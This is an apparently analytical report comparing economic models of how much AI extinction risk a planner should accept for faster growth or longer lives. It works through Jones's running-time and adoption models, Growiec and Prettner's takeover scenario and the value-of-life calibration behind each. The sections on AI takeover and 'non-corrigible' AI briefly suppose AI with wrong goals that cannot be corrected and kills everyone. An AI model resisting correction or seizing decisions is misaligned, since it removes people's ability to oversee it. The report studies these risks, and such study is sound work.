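Multiplication estimates the necessary rise well for a 1 percent risk but badly understates it for a 10 percent risk, which someone with γ = 3 would refuse whatever they were offered. These models already imply that people demand more for each percentage point of risk when the risk is large, so such behavior is not an objection to them. Rosen also found that, in theory, people who already face a higher risk of death will pay more for the same reduction in it.

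The formula relies on expected utility, under which a 10 percent chance of death is exactly a hundred times as bad as a 0.1 percent chance. Studies of wages can't test this, since hardly any job carries a 10 percent chance of death. If people consider the larger risk more than a hundred times as bad, the formula's cutoffs for the risk worth taking are too high.

Health researchers have asked people about larger risks. Hall and Jones describe surveys in which people with an illness choose between staying as they are and taking a gamble that either gives them perfect health or kills them. Someone who would accept up to a 20 percent chance of death values their current life at 80 percent of a life in perfect health. This is the same calculation as p* = 1 − u(c₀)/u(c₁), with better health in place of higher consumption.

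Hall and Jones use average scores from this research of 0.94 for people aged 20 and 0.73 for people aged 65. If we treat these scores as answers to the gamble, a typical 65-year-old would accept a 22 percent chance of immediate death for the health of a 20-year-old (calculated here). That is more than the 14.3 percent that a planner with γ = 2 and v = 6 would accept for unlimited wealth.

These answers are hypothetical, and some surveys instead ask what fraction of a year in perfect health would be as good as a full year with the illness. The answers also don't measure γ directly, because the prize is health. But they suggest that people can give sensible answers about large risks of death when the prize matters enough to them. Researchers could ask the same question with a doubling of income as the prize to measure the cutoff directly, without estimating v or γ.

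## Jones's models of faster growth and extinction risk from AI

The button problem involved a single choice. Jones adds time to it with two models. In the running-time model, the AI speeds up growth and endangers everyone for as long as it is on, and the planner decides when to switch it off. In the adoption model, all the danger comes on the first day, and the planner decides only whether to adopt the AI.

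Jones presented both models in the 2023 working paper, and his figures below come from that version. The journal version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. By April 2024 he had revised the adoption model, and the revision matters for the results on longer lives.

### How long to run the AI

While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and the hazard rate of extinction is δ. Running it for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT) and leaves a probability e^(−δT) that anyone survives. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has everything happen at once. The planner picks T, the world immediately faces all of the risk, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption from then on, with no further growth. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

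e^(−δT) · N · u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ

N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T.

Suppose the AI has already raised consumption to c, and the planner is considering a little more time. Each extra year would raise consumption by a fraction g, which adds g·u′(c)·c to yearly utility. It would also carry a probability δ of losing u(c), the whole utility of being alive. The planner should carry on as long as g·u′(c)·c is larger than δ·u(c). Dividing both sides by δ·u′(c)·c turns this into a comparison between g/δ and v(c), the value of a year of life. For γ ≥ 1, v rises as people get richer, so the planner stops at the consumption c* where

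v(c*) = g/δ

With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, g/δ is 10. The planner therefore runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, compared with six today. How much richer people have to become for that to happen depends on γ:

- If γ = 1, v = 6 + log c, so log c* is 4 and c* is about 55.
- If γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, so c* is 11/7, or 1.57.
- If γ = 3, v = 6.5c² − 0.5, so c* is 1.27.

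Dividing log c* by g gives the number of years.

| Jones's results for g = 10%, δ = 1% | Consumption (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Jones chose 10 percent growth as a deliberately generous assumption about AI. In the kind of growth model he has in mind, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

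If the hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so a planner with any of these three values of γ never switches the AI on. γ determines when planners stop, but not whether they start. They start only if g/δ is above today's v, which with 10 percent growth and v at 6 requires a hazard below 1.67 percent a year.

That threshold is sensitive to v, which is uncertain, as discussed in the previous section. If v is 4.5, the threshold rises to 2.2 percent, and a planner with log utility who faces a 2 percent hazard runs the AI for five years. If v is 10, the threshold is 1 percent, and even the log planner gains nothing by starting the AI at Jones's lower hazard, so the one-in-three risk in the table no longer arises (all calculated here).

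The log planner also prefers 40 years by a smaller margin than the table suggests. Running the AI for 40 years raises expected utility from 6 to 6.70, with a 33 percent risk of extinction. Stopping after 20 years would raise it to 6.55, which is 78 percent of the gain, with an 18 percent risk (calculated here).

### Made-up hazard rates

An obvious criticism of the running-time model is that Jones invented the hazard rates. He told SIEPR that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. But the stopping rule works for any hazard rate, so it is easy to work out the results for others.

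| Years of running the AI and total risk, g = 10% (calculated here) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 1.5% a year | 7 years, 10% | 0.9 years, 1.4% |
| Hazard of 1% a year | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% |
| Hazard of 0.5% a year | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% |
| Hazard of 0.1% a year | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% |

With log utility, making the AI safer increases the chance that it eventually kills everyone, because the planner responds to a lower hazard by running the AI for much longer. The hazards over the whole run add up to 1 − 6δ/g, which approaches 1 as δ shrinks, so the total risk rises towards a limit of 63 percent. With γ = 2, the total risk rises a little at first as δ shrinks, and then falls.

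Total risk depends on growth g and the hazard δ only through their ratio, g/δ. If AI were three times as productive and three times as dangerous, the planner would run it for a third as long, with the same final consumption and total risk. This is useful because Jones suspects that productivity and danger go together, since an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to threaten everyone.

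It also means that the contrast Jones finds between log utility and higher values of γ doesn't depend on the hazard rate, which he sets at 1 percent. If v is 6, a planner with γ = 2 would never choose a total risk above 5.4 percent, whatever the growth and hazard rates. The maximum is 2.9 percent with γ = 3 and 63 percent with log utility (calculated here).

### Planners who never stop

Jones concentrates on γ of 1 or more. With a lower γ, the stopping rule can fail completely. The first term in the formula for v(c), ū·c^(γ−1), then shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so v approaches 1/(1−γ) and goes no further. With γ = 0.85, for instance, the limit is 6.7. A planner who is waiting for v to reach 10 will wait forever. In general, the planner never stops if 1/(1−γ) is below g/δ, which is the same as

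γ < 1 − δ/g

With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, this means any γ below 0.9.

With γ = 0.85, each extra year of running the AI eventually raises utility by about 1.5 percent and lowers the chance of survival by 1 percent, so expected utility rises. After 500 years, the chance that anyone is alive is 0.7 percent, yet expected utility is about 81, compared with 6 today (calculated here). All of that expected utility comes from the small chance that people survive and are extremely rich.

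Running the AI forever would make extinction certain, which has a utility of zero, so never stopping is the worst choice available. But every stopping date is worse than some later one, so no choice of T is best, and the model can't be used to recommend huge risks in this range. When γ is just above 0.9, a best choice exists but is extreme. With γ = 0.95, the planner stops after 67 years and accepts a 49 percent risk (calculated here).

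At a 2 percent hazard, Jones's result that the planner never starts using AI holds only if γ is at least 0.8. If γ is 0.7, expected utility falls in the first years of AI, but it returns to 6 after about 32 years and then rises without limit (calculated here). Economists take values of γ below 0.8 seriously. Growiec and Prettner's range starts at 0.7, and Chetty's unadjusted average was 0.71.

### Whether to adopt AI at all

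In the adoption model, if people survive the one-off risk, consumption grows at 10 percent a year forever, compared with 2 percent without AI. Jones also gives the population a birth rate b and a death rate m, and the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date.

Population growth partly offsets discounting, so the weight on future years falls by ρ − b + m a year. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent and m at 1 percent, which makes this effective discount rate 2 percent. For γ = 2, where ū is 7, total welfare for each person alive today is then

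W = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

Without AI, this is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10 percent growth, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The risk cutoff is therefore

p* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent

The 350 is what welfare would be if everyone had unlimited consumption from now on. Under ordinary growth, welfare is 25 lower, so extra consumption can add at most 25. Growth of 10 percent adds two-thirds of that. Jones also considers an immediate *singularity*, in which consumption becomes infinite on the first day. This adds the full 25, so the cutoff is 25/350, or 7.1 percent.

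| Jones's risk cutoffs | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 to stand in for log utility, for which the singularity cutoff would be 100 percent. He told SIEPR that growth of 10 percent a year would be "just as good as a singularity". That is roughly right when γ is 2 or 3, but a planner with near-log utility would accept far more risk for a singularity than for 10 percent growth.

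The singularity cutoffs are lower than the ceilings in the previous section, which were 14.3 percent for γ = 2 and 7.7 percent for γ = 3. There, people who refused the gamble stayed at today's consumption forever. Here they get 2 percent growth anyway, so unlimited wealth is less of an improvement. With r for the effective discount rate and g₀ for growth without AI, the cutoff for a singularity is

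p* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) · 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r)

The first factor is the old ceiling. The second is 1/2 when γ is 2 and 1/3 when γ is 3, so a higher γ now lowers the cutoff through both factors.

One objection is that the ceiling itself could move. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with infinite wealth can live better today than a thousand years ago, because no money could then have bought today's medicines and machines. New products might therefore raise ū as well as consumption. If AI immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 for a planner with γ = 2, the cutoff for 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 17 percent (calculated here). Raising the ceiling by one unit is worth more than infinite consumption of existing goods, and nobody has a good way to measure such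 an increase.

### Longer lives

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The effective discount rate then falls from 2 percent to 1.5. For γ = 2, welfare with AI becomes

7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458

and the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent.

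Extra consumption can raise the utility of a year from 6 to at most 7. Longer lives add years with a utility of 6 or 7, and there is no limit to how much utility they can add. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units". Notes from his lecture to Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, describe the choice as lives against lives instead of lives against consumption.

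If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff would be 28 percent for γ = 1, 26 percent for γ = 2 and 25 percent for γ = 3 (calculated here). γ greatly affects the risk worth taking for faster growth but barely affects the risk worth taking for longer life. People who disagree about γ could still agree on how much risk to take for longer life, if they also agree that a year in a second century of life is worth as much as a year in the first. A later section discusses that assumption.

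### Population growth

Part of the benefit in those figures comes from population growth rather than longer lives. Jones holds the birth rate per person constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. After a century, there are 65 percent more people than otherwise (calculated here). The formula depends only on ρ − b + m, so an AI that left lifespans unchanged but raised the birth rate by half a point would have the same cutoff of 29 percent. Anyone who values longer lives but not a larger population therefore has reason to be cautious about this cutoff.

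Jones anticipated the objection with an example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and all have the same lifespan. If AI doubles that lifespan and the planner doesn't discount, total utility doubles, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. The population doubles here too, but it doesn't keep growing faster.

In the revised model that Houlden summarises, people discount their own future at one rate, and the planner discounts future generations at another. If people discount their own lives at 1 percent a year and face a 1 percent death rate, a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50, undiscounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or 66.7. Each life is then worth a third more, which justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction. With Jones's original discount rate, the 2023 model gives a similar answer.

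Houlden also adds population growth to the running-time model. If the population grows at a rate n while the AI is on, the stopping rule becomes

v(c*) = g/(δ − n)

Population growth of 0.5 percent a year has the same effect on the planner's decision as reducing the hazard from 1 to 0.5 percent. With γ = 2, the planner runs the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5. But the actual hazard is still 1 percent, so the total risk of extinction rises to 10.4 percent (calculated here). If the population growth rate is at least as high as the hazard rate, the planner never stops, whatever γ is, because bounded utility limits how much each person can gain from AI but not the number of people who gain.

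harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on LessWrong, finds it silly to assume that AI could double lifespans without changing the birth rate. With population growth of 2 percent instead of 1, harsimony's version of the adoption model accepts a 52 percent risk, compared with 30 percent in the original. A planner who used such a cutoff for several decisions in a row would almost certainly wipe everyone out. As a remedy, harsimony gives the planner diminishing returns to population as well as to consumption. The accepted risk falls to 36 percent if welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8 percent with a more sharply curved function.

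The problem with the logarithmic version is that it makes the planner indifferent between today's population and extinction. To simplify the derivation, harsimony sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, the same utility assigned to extinction. The justification given is that shifting a utility function changes nothing, but a shift does matter once extinction is fixed at zero, for the same reason that ū matters. Population may have diminishing returns, but the results would depend on a constant that nobody has estimated.

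### Caring more about the future

In the adoption model, the expectation that a planner who cares more about future generations will accept less risk of extinction is right in some cases and badly wrong in others. The table shows the singularity cutoffs for γ = 2. The figures for 1 and −0.45 percent are Jones's, and the rest were calculated for this report.

| ρ − b | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
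|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 52% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |
| −0.5% | 2.9% | 100% |

When mortality doesn't change, the cutoff falls because people would get rich eventually without AI. A singularity greatly helps the next few generations but does little for people a thousand years from now, who would have been close to the ceiling on utility anyway. With γ = 2, the total gain from a singularity is 25 at the original discount rate and can't exceed 50 even with no discounting. The loss from extinction has no such limit, because it includes every future year. The risk worth taking therefore approaches zero as the effective discount rate does.

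This argument relies on bounded utility. With log utility and 10 percent growth, the gap in utility between the two futures widens forever. Lowering the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, as Jones does, then raises the cutoff from 36 to 60 percent, even without longer lives (calculated here). So γ determines both how much risk a patient planner accepts and whether patience makes the planner more or less cautious.

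When AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises for every γ in Jones's table. With ρ − b at −0.45 percent, the effective discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A steady stream of utility is worth 11 times as much at the lower rate, so the planner will accept an extinction risk of about 10 in 11. Jones finds cutoffs above 90 percent even for γ = 3.

The 90 percent figure deserves little weight. Jones chose −0.45 percent to keep welfare finite, and lowering it slightly, to −0.5 percent, makes welfare with AI infinite and any risk short of certain extinction acceptable. The result also depends on the extra population growth, which a patient planner adds up over an infinite future. If the number of births stays the same and people still discount their own lives at 1 percent, as in Houlden's account of the revised model, doubling lifespans makes each generation's lives worth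 a third more. The gain from longer life then justifies a 25 percent risk, no matter how little the planner discounts later generations.

### Growth without AI

In the running-time model, the economy doesn't grow unless the AI is running. Houlden instead lets it grow at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. A planner with a γ of 1.01 then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and some planners with a higher γ no longer run it at all.

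This correction matters more than Houlden's description of it as mostly modest suggests. In Jones's own example of 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, a planner with γ = 2 would not start the AI unless the discount rate was above 7 percent a year. With log utility and a 2 percent discount rate, the planner would run the AI for 10 years instead of 40, for a total risk of about 10 percent instead of 33 (both calculated here). The best-known numbers in the paper, 33 percent and 4 percent, are therefore too high if ordinary growth would continue without AI. The correction is smaller when AI produces faster growth, and Houlden finds little change in his cases with 30 percent growth.

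### The option to wait

Both models also leave out the possibility of using the AI later, when it is safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk has come down, and that calculations like his apply once it can't come down any further. His cutoffs don't include any loss from extinction beyond the individual deaths.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the decision to that of a patient considering a dangerous operation. The patient's choice depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. But waiting can also harm the patient, and the paper argues that people alive today might live longer on average if superintelligence arrived reasonably soon.

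The adoption model can be used to calculate how much safer AI must become to justify a delay. Suppose the one-off risk is 4 percent today and mortality doesn't change. With γ = 2, the cutoff for 10 percent growth is 4.9 percent, so adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but waiting a year is better still if it would reduce the risk by more than 0.12 percentage points. A planner with log utility would wait only for a reduction of more than 0.66 points (both thresholds calculated here). A risk below the cutoff is therefore not enough to justify adopting AI now, and a higher γ reduces the safety improvement needed to justify waiting.

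Houlden's first results suggested that a higher γ weakens the case for pausing. He let the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of delay. Some planners with a γ close to 1 paused for years, but those with a higher γ had no reason to pause at all. If the hazard fell by 10 percent a year, a 5-year pause would reduce a 1 percent hazard to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause would reduce it to 0.27 percent. In August 2025, he reported an error in his code, which had selected choices that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. After correcting the error, he found that pausing is worthwhile in more cases.

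## Where zero utility is set, and why tolerances differ so widely

With γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year, and 7.1 percent for a singularity. Growiec and Prettner ask nearly the same question with the same kind of utility function and the same γ, but their planner accepts only about 0.001 percent. Almost all of this gap arises because the two models set utility to zero at different levels of consumption.

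### A fast future against a safe one

Growiec and Prettner study *transformative AI*, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that growth can only take off if such an AI also takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise limit it. Their planner therefore chooses between two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year forever and AI poses no risk. With one, consumption grows at between 5 and 40 percent a year, but the AI may have the wrong goals and kill everyone.

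As in Jones's adoption model, the largest immediate risk worth taking is p* = 1 − W₀/W_A, where W₀ is total discounted utility in the slow, safe future and W_A is the total in the fast future if nothing goes wrong. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only after T years, and calculate the earliest T that the planner would accept. The table gives their results for a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent.

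| γ | Largest acceptable immediate risk | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

With γ = 0.7, the fast future has infinite value, so the planner accepts any immediate risk short of certain extinction. The planner would even accept certain extinction in 20 years in return for becoming about 440 times richer by then (this report's calculation).

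At one point the paper gives the cutoff for γ = 1.5 as 0.0028 percent. This is a slip, since the table lists 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent, and the paper's discussion uses 0.28 percent.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, treated γ = 2 as the realistic case and reported a tolerance of one in a hundred thousand. The April 2026 revision added γ = 0.7 and γ = 1.5 and made 1.5 the baseline. The change from 2 to 1.5 alone made the headline tolerance about 240 times larger (calculated here).

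For γ above 1, the two columns of the table contain nearly the same information. Utility is so close to its upper bound that every year is worth almost the same before discounting. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the years after the 196th carry e^(−0.03×196), or 0.28 percent, of the planner's total weight on the future. Losing everything after year 196 is therefore about as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now.

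Growiec and Prettner say that more patient planners accept a higher immediate risk, which is true for γ = 1 but not for γ = 2. In their table, with 30 percent growth, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the cutoff from 34 to 88 percent when γ = 1, but lowers it from 0.0013 to 0.0002 percent when γ = 2. Jones's singularity cutoffs also fall as the discount rate falls, if mortality doesn't change.

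### Risks that arrive later

An AI might start with the right goals and go wrong later because nobody can correct it when circumstances change. Growiec and Prettner call such an AI *non-corrigible*. With γ = 1.5 and an immediate risk of 0.003 percent, their planner accepts up to a 1.2 percent chance that the AI is non-corrigible and kills everyone after 50 years. This cutoff is higher than the 0.28 percent cutoff for an immediate risk because the planner discounts future losses.

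They also model a hazard that rises as people consume more. Fast growth might have side effects such as pollution, new weapons or a loss of purpose in an automated world, and an AI with fixed goals might not respond to them. The hazard rate in year t is

m(t) = ε · log C(t)

where C is consumption and ε sets how dangerous it is. If consumption grows at a constant rate, the hazard rises by the same amount every year and eventually makes extinction certain. Growiec and Prettner report that a planner with γ = 1.5 would never accept this.

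The planner does prefer fast growth when ε is small enough, because the risk vanishes as ε approaches zero. The planner would accept an ε of up to about 0.000004, which means a hazard of about 0.004 percent a year at the start and 0.01 percent after 50 years (calculated here). In another version, where the hazard rises only to a fixed maximum, the same planner accepts a maximum of about 0.009 percent a year.

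### A unit of consumption

All these results depend on the utility function, which is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)  if γ ≠ 1

u(C) = log C  if γ = 1

This is the CRRA formula with ū equal to 1/(γ−1). Utility is zero when C is 1, and Growiec and Prettner define one unit of consumption as the minimum a person needs to survive. Anyone who consumes less dies, and death also has a utility of zero. The value of being alive therefore depends on the ratio of people's current consumption to the subsistence level.

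The paper doesn't state that number, but we can work it out from the results. With γ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/C, so if consumption today is C₀, total utility is

W = 1/ρ − 1/(C₀(ρ + g))

With a discount rate of 3 percent, W is about 33.3 at either growth rate, and raising growth from 1.75 to 30 percent adds 18.0/C₀ to it. The cutoff is therefore about 0.54/C₀. In the table, the cutoff is 0.0000115, so C₀ must be about 47,000. The entries for γ = 1 and γ = 1.5 give the same C₀ (calculated here).

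This puts subsistence at one 47,000th of today's consumption. Jones has used $40,000 and $56,000 for average American consumption, and 47,000 lies between them, so one unit may be a dollar a year. That is far too low for a subsistence level. People in the least developed countries consume about a fiftieth as much as Americans, and by this measure even they would consume more than 900 times what they need to survive.

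With such a low zero point, v, the value of a year of life in years of current consumption, becomes enormous when γ is above 1. In this model,

v = (C₀^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1), or log C₀ if γ = 1

| Implied value of life if C₀ is 47,000 (calculated here) | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of life, in years of consumption | 11 | 432 | 47,000 |
| A year of life, at $40,000 of consumption | $430,000 | $17 million | $1.9 billion |
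| Forty years of life | $17 million | $690 million | $75 billion |

The US government values a life at about $10 million, so the result for log utility is reasonable. The results for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 are far from what people's choices imply. With γ = 2, nobody would accept a one-off risk of death above 1 in 47,000 for any pay rise, even a permanent one. With γ = 1.5, a single 1-in-1,000 risk would require a permanent pay rise of 63 percent (both calculated here). The workers whom Thaler and Rosen studied took an extra risk of that size every year for about $200.

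### The same model with a measured value of life

The table shows how the results of Growiec and Prettner's model change when we move only the zero point, with a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent. In the last row, we choose ū separately for each γ so that v is 6, as in Jones's calibration. We calculated every row except the first for this report.

| Largest acceptable immediate risk | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
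|---|---|---|---|
| Zero utility at 1/47,000 of today's consumption | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Zero utility at 1/4,700 | 51% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Zero utility at 1/50 | 68% | 9% | 1.1% |
| Year of life worth 6 years of consumption | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |

With γ = 2, raising the subsistence level tenfold also raises the acceptable risk tenfold, so someone who measured subsistence in units of ten dollars instead of one would reach a very different conclusion about AI. With log utility, the same change only raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 51 percent.

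When v is 6, the cutoff for γ = 2 is 7.8 percent, close to Jones's figures. The remaining difference comes from the discount rate and the growth rates. Conversely, putting a v of 47,000 into Jones's formula for a singularity, with γ = 2, lowers his cutoff from 7.1 percent to about 0.001 percent (calculated here). The two papers differ far more in the value they assign to life than in their assumptions about AI.

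This also changes how much γ seems to matter. Growiec and Prettner stress that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, and in their table, raising γ from 1 to 2 makes the acceptable risk about 39,000 times smaller. With v held at 6, the same increase makes it 7.5 times smaller (both ratios are calculated here). That is still a large effect, but most of the original sensitivity comes from the value of life, which rises steeply with γ if the zero point stays fixed.

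The other results also become less extreme. The earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 42 years to 34 with γ = 1, from 196 to 63 with γ = 1.5, and from 379 to 85 with γ = 2. A planner with γ = 1.5 would accept a constant hazard of about 0.5 percent a year (all calculated here), compared with the paper's maximum of 0.009 percent.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with a realistic γ would nearly always avoid transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. With their 0.28 percent cutoff, even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent for the risk of AI doom is too high. With a cutoff of 16 percent, that risk would be well worth taking, but the 20 percent they list as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's estimate would still be too high. The planner's decision then depends on whose estimate is right, which hardly mattered with the original cutoffs.

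### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner also suppose that nobody can stop AI, and ask what fixed share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to make it safe. They report figures only for γ = 1, because planners with a higher γ would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption to remove the risk.

With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and 92 percent to avoid certain extinction in 100 years.

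These figures hardly depend on where utility is zero. With log utility, the share worth paying to remove an immediate risk p is

1 − e^(−p(v + g/ρ))

In this example, the value of future growth, g/ρ, is 10. Growiec and Prettner's v is 10.8, so the exponent for a 10 percent risk is −2.08. If v is 6, the exponent is −1.6, and the planner would still give up 80 percent of consumption (calculated here). Their case for spending much more on safety is therefore stronger than their case for refusing AI, at least for a planner with log utility and a risk as high as 10 percent.

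Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption is also less of a sacrifice than it sounds if the economy grows at 30 percent a year. People would start on an eighth of today's consumption, return to today's level after about seven years, and stay about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been (calculated here). The willingness to pay depends on that growth, so it isn't a good guide to what a country growing at 2 percent should spend.

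For the hazard that rises with consumption, Growiec and Prettner again find that the planner would give up almost everything to remove it. This follows from their choice of the hazard's size, ε, which they set for each combination of growth and discounting so that the planner is indifferent between the risky AI and no AI. Removing the hazard is then worth exactly as much as moving from slow growth to fast, safe growth, whatever the probability of extinction.

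The claim that planners with a γ above 1 would give up almost all consumption depends on the zero point. Suppose γ is 2 and consumption doesn't grow. To avoid a 10 percent risk, a planner with Growiec and Prettner's zero point would let everyone's consumption fall to about $8.50 a year, while a planner with v at 6 would give up 37.5 percent of consumption (both figures are this report's calculations).

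### Lives that count for less than nothing

Jones avoids these results by fitting ū to the value of life, but his curve then scores very poor people's lives below death. If today's average American consumption is 1, the level at which his utility function reaches zero is

z = (1 + (γ−1)v)^(−1/(γ−1)), or e^(−v) if γ = 1

| Zero utility when v = 6 (calculated here) | Share of average US consumption | Dollars a year |
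|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 1/403 | $100 |
| γ = 1.5 | 1/16 | $2,500 |
| γ = 2 | 1/7 | $5,700 |
| γ = 3 | 28% | $11,000 |

Someone who consumes a fiftieth as much as the average American lives on about $800 a year. If γ is 2, a year of that person's life has a utility of −43. A year of an average American's life has a utility of 6, so it would take about seven such years to offset it.

Nobody in Jones's model is that poor, but the problem would arise for anyone who applied his utility function to the whole world. Suppose seven-eighths of people consumed as much as the average American and one-eighth consumed a fiftieth as much. With γ = 2, we calculate that total utility would be slightly negative, so the planner would prefer immediate extinction to the status quo.

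The formula is also unreliable just above the zero point. Someone with a sixth of average American consumption, about $6,700 a year, has a utility of 1. Doubling their consumption would raise their utility to 4, so the formula implausibly implies that they should accept up to a 75 percent chance of death in exchange. With Growiec and Prettner's zero point and the same γ, they should refuse any risk above 0.006 percent, which is also implausible (both percentages are calculated here).

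For someone who consumes $800 a year, Growiec and Prettner's version with γ = 2 implies that a year of life is worth about $750,000, while Jones's implies a value below zero. With log utility and v at 6 for the average American, a year of the poorer person's life would be worth about $1,700, or two years of their consumption, which is at least plausible (all calculated here).

### Fitting both ends of the curve

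A CRRA function with a utility constant has only two free parameters, γ and ū. The measured value of life and a plausible zero point each impose one condition on them, so together they determine γ.

Lives in the least developed countries count as worth living only if utility reaches zero below a fiftieth of average American consumption. If it reaches zero exactly there, v for an average American is 3.9 with γ = 1, 12 with γ = 1.5, 49 with γ = 2 and about 1,250 with γ = 3. A v of 6 requires a γ of about 1.2. Even a v of 10 requires a γ of only about 1.4, and a lower zero point would reduce it further (all calculated here). With γ at 2 or more, no single CRRA curve fits both the measured value of life and a believable zero point.

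One solution is to accept a γ close to 1, which agrees with Chetty's evidence from working hours and leads to high tolerances. With γ at 1.2 and v at 6, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's main example accepts a 30 percent risk of extinction (calculated here). But it would be odd to accept that result because of the curve's shape at $800 a year. The planner's gain depends on how much life improves as consumption rises above today's American level, and we can learn little about that from the lives of the very poor.

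A better repair is to let the curve bend differently at the bottom. For example, we could add a fixed amount a to consumption inside the formula, which for γ = 2 gives

u(c) = A − 1/(c + a)

Utility then no longer falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If a is 0.17, or about $6,900 a year, and A is 5.23, a year of life for an average American is worth 6 years of consumption, and utility reaches zero at a fiftieth of the average American's consumption. The constant a could represent what people have without buying it, such as home-grown food and help from their families, but here it is chosen only to make the curve fit.

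The acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's example is 9.3 percent under this function and 7.8 percent under the ordinary CRRA curve with γ = 2 and v = 6 (calculated here). Jones's cutoffs for γ = 2 therefore don't depend much on the absurd scores his formula gives to poor people's lives.

The drawback is that relative risk aversion is no longer constant. It is about 0.2 at a fiftieth of today's consumption and 1.7 at today's level, and it approaches 2 as people get richer. Scale invariance no longer holds, but it already failed once death was a possible outcome. The choice of a and the shape of the curve at high consumption are also unsettled, so the new function makes the scores more sensible but adds no evidence about how much people would gain from enormous wealth.

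Growiec and Prettner suggest a different generalisation, *Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences*, which use separate numbers for risk aversion and for willingness to shift consumption between dates. This would remove one restriction of CRRA, but the modeller would still have to decide how good life is compared with death. If Growiec and Prettner again set utility to zero at a 47,000th of today's consumption, the value of life could be just as implausible as before.

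## Spending on safety as consumption grows

In most of the models so far, the planner can only take a risk or refuse it. If money can reduce the risk, the planner also has to decide how much to spend, and the best amount changes as people get richer. Giving up a dollar lowers utility less in a rich society than in a poor one, and a rich society loses more utility if everyone dies. The parameter γ determines how fast both change as consumption grows.

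### The share of income worth spending

Suppose people spend a share s of their income y on safety, so that x = sy goes to safety and c = (1 − s)y to consumption. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises, and extinction destroys a future with a discounted utility of V. One more dollar of safety costs people u′(c) in lost consumption and gains them −δ′(x)V in expected utility, where δ′(x) is negative because spending lowers the risk. The planner should keep spending until the cost and the gain are equal:

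u′(c) = −δ′(x)·V

In his 2025 paper on AI safety spending, Jones rearranges this condition to get

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V/(u′(c)c)

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The last term is the value of the future in years of current consumption, which Jones puts at about 180 for an average American. Even if η is only 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of their income on safety.

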